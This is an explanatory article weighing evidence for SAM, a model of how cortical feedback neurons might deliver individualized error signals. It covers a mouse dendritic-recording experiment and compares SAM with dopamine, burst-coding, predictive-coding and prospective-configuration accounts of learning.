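In each of six mice, the researchers chose 8 or 10 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, a region toward the back of the brain, and randomly split them into two equal groups, P+ and P−. A microscope tracked a protein that glows when a neuron is active, and a computer subtracted the average activity of the P− group from that of the P+ group. The difference rotated a striped pattern on a screen in front of the mouse. P+ activity turned the stripes toward a target angle, and P− activity turned them away.

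A mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the target so that the neurons' ordinary activity would reach it in about half of trials. Success averaged 63% over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. The mice could improve by raising P+ activity, lowering P− activity or both. On average they quieted the P− neurons and left the P+ neurons about as active as before.

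### Opposite signals in the dendrites

The chosen cells were pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Their cell bodies are in layer 5, one of the deeper layers, and each cell has a long dendrite that rises toward the surface and branches into a tuft in layer 1. Forward inputs arrive mostly near the cell body and feedback inputs mostly in the tuft, so in several theories the tuft receives the teaching signals.

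Francioni and colleagues recorded each dendrite at two depths, close to the cell body and just below the tuft. The two places nearly always lit up together, but their relative brightness varied. The researchers fitted a line that predicted the size of an event in the upper dendrite from its size near the cell body, then calculated the residual, which is the actual size in the upper dendrite minus the predicted size. If the line predicts 1.0 and the upper dendrite reaches 1.2, the residual is +0.2, and the dendrite has amplified the event. If the upper dendrite reaches only 0.8, the residual is −0.2.

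These residuals contained some information about the task. A statistical classifier used them to tell rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy after the outcome. In the two seconds before the outcome, it predicted whether a trial would succeed with 57% accuracy. Chance was about 50% in both cases.

The main test compared P+ and P− neurons. A single broadcast error signal would affect their dendrites in the same way, whereas individualized signals should affect them in opposite ways. The table gives the average residuals in standard deviations.

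| Neurons | While the error was falling | While the error was rising |
|---|---|---|
| P+ | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| P− | −0.14 | 0.05 |

P+ dendrites were relatively amplified when the stripes moved toward the target, and P− dendrites when they moved away. The differences between the groups are only about 0.15 standard deviations, but all six mice showed the pattern. If each mouse had been equally likely to show this pattern or its opposite, there would have been a 1 in 64 chance of all six showing the predicted one. That consistency is more persuasive than the preprint's very small p-values, because the tests must count the same cells on different days. They include 292 P+ and 240 P− neurons for periods of falling error, but the six mice had at most 60 such neurons in total.

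### How well does this match SAM?

The signals in the mice were individualized, but they do not look like the errors in SAM. Until the stripes reach the target, the difference between P+ and P− activity is too small, so gradient descent would keep sending P+ neurons a positive signal and P− neurons a negative one, with larger signals when the target was further away. In the mice, which group had the higher signal depended on whether the error was rising or falling. When periods of rising and falling error are weighted equally, both groups average about −0.05, leaving no lasting difference between them. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the residuals followed changes in the error rather than the error itself, and say that their results might also fit target propagation.

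The pattern in the table could also arise if dendritic inputs simply helped to drive the cells without teaching them anything, because an input that excites a P+ neuron reduces the error and one that excites a P− neuron increases it. The researchers found the same pattern in neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of period, which makes this explanation less likely. But they leave open how much the signals guide changes in synapses and how much they are part of the brain's moment-to-moment computation.

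To test whether mice needed these signals to learn, the team used light in a second group to activate a type of inhibitory neuron in layer 1 that quiets the upper dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice did not learn. Their success rate averaged 51% in early sessions and 56% in later ones, and neither figure differed significantly from chance.

This is the experiment's strongest evidence that the dendrites matter for learning. However, besides removing a teaching signal, the light cut the rate of activity near the cell bodies by about 79% in the researchers' recordings. They recalibrated the target with the light on, so lower activity did not automatically make the task harder, but a mouse whose neurons are rarely active still has fewer chances to discover what works.

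The largest gap for SAM is that the researchers observed signals in dendrites and changes in neurons' activity, but didn't measure the synapses that changed. They also don't know where the signals come from. Higher areas of the cortex could send them, chemicals such as dopamine could carry them, or the local circuit could compute them. Nor do they know whether errors pass down from one stage to the next, as they do in SAM's feedback stream.

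SAM alternates between forward and feedback signals. Francioni and colleagues call running the two at different times biologically implausible, and propose that dendrites let a neuron receive both at once. SAM's wiring fits this proposal better than its timing does, since V̄ synapses could sit in the dendritic tuft and W synapses near the cell body.

Work from another laboratory supports the general idea that a neuron's tuft dendrites and cell body can carry different information. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) studied mice that licked a water port on the left or right after a sound. According to a reviewer's summary on the journal's *Peer review process* page, activity in the tufts followed the sound closely, while activity in the cell bodies more often accompanied tongue movements and contact with the port. These results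 are not evidence for the four kinds of plastic connection in SAM.

A result from layer 5 of one region would not necessarily hold elsewhere. Michalowski notes in MIT's announcement that the rules of learning may differ between parts of the brain and may change as the brain matures.

### Can one synapse teach another?

SAM's forward synapses change according to signals that reach the same neuron through other synapses. Heterosynaptic effects of this general kind are well established. In the appendix to their preprint, Liao and colleagues cite Kandel and Tauc, who reported in 1965 that in the sea slug *Aplysia*, activity in one pathway could strengthen the effect of another. They also cite evidence that a synapse can strengthen because of its own input and its neighbors' input, without the whole neuron becoming strongly active.

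They suggest several ways this might happen. Calcium that enters at one active synapse can spread to others nearby and activate enzymes that change their strength. The receiving neuron can release messengers such as nitric oxide, which diffuse back to the incoming fibers and affect those that are also active. The relative timing of inputs to neighboring synapses may matter too.

But SAM needs a much more specific rule. Every active W synapse on a neuron must respond to the sum of the V̄ signals arriving at that neuron, in proportion to the synapse's own input, and the response must reverse when the sum is negative. Experiments showing that one synapse makes another easier to strengthen do not establish that synapses follow this rule.

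Distance is another difficulty, because if V̄ synapses are in the tuft of a layer 5 neuron and W synapses are near its cell body, hundreds of micrometers separate them. Local chemistry could hardly carry the teaching signal that far. In the hippocampus, Harvey and Svoboda found in 2007 that strengthening one synapse made its neighbors easier to strengthen, but only within about 10 micrometers. An electrical event traveling along the dendrite could cover the distance, and Liao and colleagues suggest in their February 2026 manuscript that bursts of impulses might make SAM more effective. But a teaching signal carried electrically would probably affect the neuron's firing, which SAM's cross-connections are not supposed to do.

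Huh noted that no one has directly found purely modulatory synapses of this kind in the cortex. However, Liao and colleagues cite one observation that suggests driving and modulatory connections are separate. Shutting down V1, the first visual area of the cortex, also silences V2, the next one, but V1 stays active when V2 is shut down, so V1 does not need feedback from V2 to fire.

Feedback may still change *how* V1 fires. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) describes an experiment in which Hamm and colleagues showed awake mice a series of images with occasional surprises. When the researchers suppressed input from the prefrontal cortex to V1, neurons in V1 became less selective for the surprising images. Real feedback seems to fall between SAM's two categories, too weak to drive a region by itself but strong enough to alter its responses.

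### Plastic synapses in layer 1

SAM requires feedback connections to change in adults. If they never did, a theory with fixed feedback, such as feedback alignment, would look better. Liao and colleagues cite several studies that suggest that they do. Dendritic spines, the small bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit, appear and disappear in layer 1 of the adult mouse cortex, and they do so more during learning.

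The manuscript also relies on a 2020 *Science* paper by Doron and colleagues, who trained rodents to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the part of the cortex that handles touch. Learning depended on fibers that reach layer 1 from the perirhinal cortex, a region closely connected with the hippocampus. As the animals learned, some layer 5 neurons began to fire in bursts and their dendrites became more excitable. Disrupting activity in the dendrites suppressed learning.

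This shows that feedback to layer 1 can be necessary for learning, but not that the feedback synapses themselves store what the animal learns. Those synapses could stay at constant strength and carry a teaching signal while other synapses change, as in feedback alignment. The same caution applies to another study the group cites. Bajo and colleagues (2010) found that ferrets needed a descending pathway from the auditory cortex to relearn to locate sounds after losing normal hearing in one ear.

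The spine studies come closer to measuring a change in the connections, but researchers can't tell from a changing spine alone where its input comes from, because layer 1 receives fibers from many regions. To assign a synapse to SAM, they would need to identify both of the cells it connects. A synapse from a feedback neuron to a forward neuron would belong to V̄, and one to another feedback neuron would belong to W̄.

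Another complication is that SAM has no inhibitory neurons that target dendrites. Abs and colleagues reported in 2018 that such neurons in layer 1 also change with learning, and Francioni's team disrupted learning by activating neurons of this kind. Liao and colleagues expect that a more realistic version of SAM would include them.

### More feedback than forward fibers

SAM learned best in simulations when its feedback stream was several times as wide as its forward stream. As a biological parallel, Liao and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Farran Briggs on the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Feedback synapses from V1 to the visual thalamus can outnumber those from the retina by about ten to one.

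Inputs to a forward unit in SAM can be roughly compared with synapses on a relay cell. With 200 forward units and 1,500 feedback units in each layer, a forward unit receives 200 inputs through W and 1,500 through V̄, or 7.5 times as many. A relay cell with ten feedback synapses for every retinal one has a similar imbalance.

However, the thalamus is not a layer of the cortex, and its ratio may not hold between cortical areas. A brain could also have many feedback fibers for reasons unrelated to errors, such as directing attention, supplying predictions or adjusting how strongly the relay responds. The 2024 preprint notes that short-term modulation of this kind is the usual explanation for feedback connections. The ratio was also known before anyone simulated SAM, so the model can accommodate it but did not predict it.

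A stronger test would compare brain regions. If wide feedback streams exist because they improve learning, regions with more feedback neurons for their size should learn more efficiently when other differences are small. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that energy and wiring demands could also affect the ratio, so even this relationship might be weak.

### The eight tests

Liao and colleagues propose eight tests for identified circuits. For each of the four pathway types, researchers would check whether the connections exist at appreciable strength and whether they change with experience. The table gives the predictions of three theories.

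| Pathway | Feedback alignment | Weight mirroring | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward to forward, W | Present, plastic | Present, plastic | Present, plastic |
| Feedback to feedback, W̄ | Present, fixed | Present, plastic | Present, plastic |
| Forward to feedback, V | Absent | Absent | Present, plastic |
| Feedback to forward, V̄ | Absent | Absent | Present, plastic |

Finding that W̄ changes during learning would count against feedback alignment, but it would not favor SAM over weight mirroring. Only evidence about the cross-connections can do that. Since "absent" here means fixed one-to-one links, researchers would have to show that each neuron connects to many neurons in the other stream and that those connections change as the animal learns.

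Finding that V̄ stays fixed while an animal learns a task that depends on the circuit would damage SAM most. V̄ was the most useful addition in the group's freezing experiments, and SAM needs it to deliver errors to the right cells. Evidence that each forward neuron has exactly one feedback partner from the start would be almost as damaging, since SAM is meant to explain how learning could work without such pairs. A fixed W̄ would also contradict the full model, but a looser version might still hold, because the simulated network still learned something when only W and V̄ could change.

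Passing all eight tests would be weaker evidence for the circuit than failing one would be against it. Cortical neurons connect in so many ways, and so many of their synapses are plastic, that a large sample of cortex might pass whatever learning rule the brain used. Passing would be stronger evidence if researchers had first identified the feedback stream by its function, by finding neurons that carry errors down from a higher area. Nobody has yet done this for a circuit like SAM.

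The tests also don't check for self-assembly, so a circuit that genes had wired precisely before birth would pass all eight if it remained plastic afterward. The 2024 preprint included self-assembly from random connections in a separate list of five predictions. Testing that prediction would require tracking the connections between the two streams as they formed, to see whether they started out disordered and whether learning signals organized them.

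The February manuscript also predicts that error signals control plasticity at the synapses they reach, and that blocking plasticity in V̄ would remove some of the benefits of learning even if W could still change. Another prediction, from the 2024 list, is that feedback pathways respond to their inputs differently from forward ones, and perhaps at different speeds. SAM's theory also implies that V and V̄ should come to match. Finding a match would not settle whether SAM is right, because ordinary Hebbian learning can also strengthen connections in both directions between neurons that are active together. If V and V̄ clearly did not match after long training, that would be harder to explain under SAM.

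### Broadcast reward signals

Dopamine is the best-known alternative to individualized errors. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. They release dopamine over large numbers of cells. In a typical model, a burst of dopamine strengthens the synapses that were active just before it. Harnett accepts that this kind of learning works but considers it inefficient because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal."

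Such a rule could in principle have solved the task in Harnett's experiment. P+ neurons would tend to be active just before a reward and P− neurons quiet, so the same dopamine signal would affect the two groups differently. The rule is slow, but that would matter much less with only 8 or 10 neurons in control than in a large network. The evidence against a purely broadcast signal is that the dendrites of the two groups behaved in opposite ways, not that the mice learned.

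The two mechanisms could also work together, with dopamine determining when a neuron learns and signals in its dendrites determining in which direction. Francioni and colleagues note that other studies have found that dopamine contributes to learning in similar brain-computer interface tasks, and they consider it a strong candidate for further study.

### Bursts as error signals

In a 2021 model by Payeur and colleagues, a neuron sends two signals through the same axon. The total number of firing events, whether single impulses or bursts, carries the forward signal. The share of events that are bursts carries the feedback signal, because input to the upper dendrite makes bursts more likely.

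Suppose a neuron usually produces bursts in 20% of its events. Its active synapses strengthen if feedback raises that share to 30% and weaken if feedback lowers it to 10%. The neuron can therefore represent a negative error without a negative firing rate, unlike SAM's feedback units. Some types of synapse respond more to bursts and others more to isolated impulses, so they can separate the two messages.

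The experiment by Doron and colleagues supports this account better than it supports SAM, because bursts appeared in layer 5 neurons during learning. Artificially triggered bursts could also bring out the learned response, while regular trains of impulses could not. This links bursts to what the animals had learned, but it does not show that each burst carried an error with the right size and sign. The burst model also needs suitable feedback weights, so it still faces the problem that SAM was designed to solve. The two could be combined, with bursts carrying the signals and SAM's rules setting the connections.

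### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, signals travel in the opposite directions from those in SAM. Higher areas send down predictions of what lower areas should be detecting, and lower areas send up the differences between those predictions and their input.

According to *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026), predictive coding has pyramidal neurons in the upper layers (2 and 3) carry errors to the next area and those in the deeper layers (5 and 6) send predictions back. SAM doesn't specify which cells do what, so predictive coding is easier to test with recordings from known cell types.

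Some of those recordings look favorable. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* describes an experiment in which Gillon and colleagues showed mice squares that sometimes moved against the expected flow. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 responded differently from those in layer 5 to expected and unexpected movement, and the difference grew over several days. Hamm and colleagues found that the upper layers had more surprise-detecting neurons than the deeper ones.

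These results show that the cortex represents surprise, but surprise is not necessarily the same as error in a task. An unexpected square can produce a strong response even if the mouse has nothing to gain by predicting it. The experiments therefore don't rule out a separate feedback stream for errors in behavior.

*Predictive Coding* (2021) points out that predictive coding also leaves one strong feedback pathway in the brain unexplained. It suggests that this pathway might let predictions at one level influence predictions at the level below without passing through the error neurons. SAM has an obvious role for direct connections between feedback neurons, which W̄ provides, but a role in the model is not evidence that the pathway carries errors.

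In a 2026 preprint, Vasilevskaya and Keller compared two versions of predictive processing that disagree about layer 5. In one, layer 5 passes unexplained sensory input to the error neurons of layers 2 and 3. In the other, it holds an internal representation and sends those neurons predictions. The researchers measured how particular types of neuron in layer 5 influenced those in layers 2 and 3, and vice versa, and found results that conflicted with each version. They propose a hybrid in which the cortex predicts its own internal representations. Experiments of this kind cannot test SAM until the model specifies which cortical layers contain its two streams.

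### Changing activity before changing weights

In 2024, Song and colleagues proposed another account in *Nature Neuroscience*, which they call prospective configuration. The neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity easier to produce. In backpropagation, the weights change first, and the activity changes the next time the network runs.

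The three-unit chain from earlier sections, with an input of 1, weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and a target of 1, shows the difference. The hidden unit's activity is normally 0.5. When a simple predictive coding network holds the output at 1, the hidden unit settles at about 0.78, the value that best fits both its input and the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight grows by 0.028 and the second by 0.054, compared with 0.032 and 0.04 under backpropagation.

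Song and colleagues argue that prospective configuration reduces interference between memories. They imagine a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. If an injured ear stops the bear from hearing the water, backpropagation would weaken connections that the expected smell also depends on. Prospective configuration adjusts other connections at the same time to protect the smell. They also found that the principle reproduced patterns in several learning experiments with people and rats. That evidence comes from behavior and activity, which more than one circuit could produce. In the simple version above, the hidden unit also needs the forward weight of 0.4 to find its compromise, so weight transport remains a problem.

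### Learning without errors from above

The cortex might not need to send task errors through many layers. In recurrent predictive learning, a 2026 model from researchers in Basel and at Harvard, a network learns without labels by predicting its next internal representation of visual or auditory input. In the version with several levels, each level learns from its own predictions and receives no gradients from the levels above.

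In the reviews published with *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures*, the reviewers praised the model's simplicity and its resemblance to some brain recordings. One reviewer found it unclear which quantity in the model should match those recordings, because the model uses its prediction error to change weights but never passes it between units, whereas brain recordings measure the activity that neurons use to communicate. Another reviewer thought the moving images in some of the tests might be too predictable to show that the method would work in natural conditions.

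SAM is clearer on the first point because its errors are the activities of feedback neurons, which researchers could in principle record. It is weaker on where those errors come from, because it depends on an error module that already has the correct answer, whereas recurrent predictive learning gets its targets from whatever the animal perceives next.
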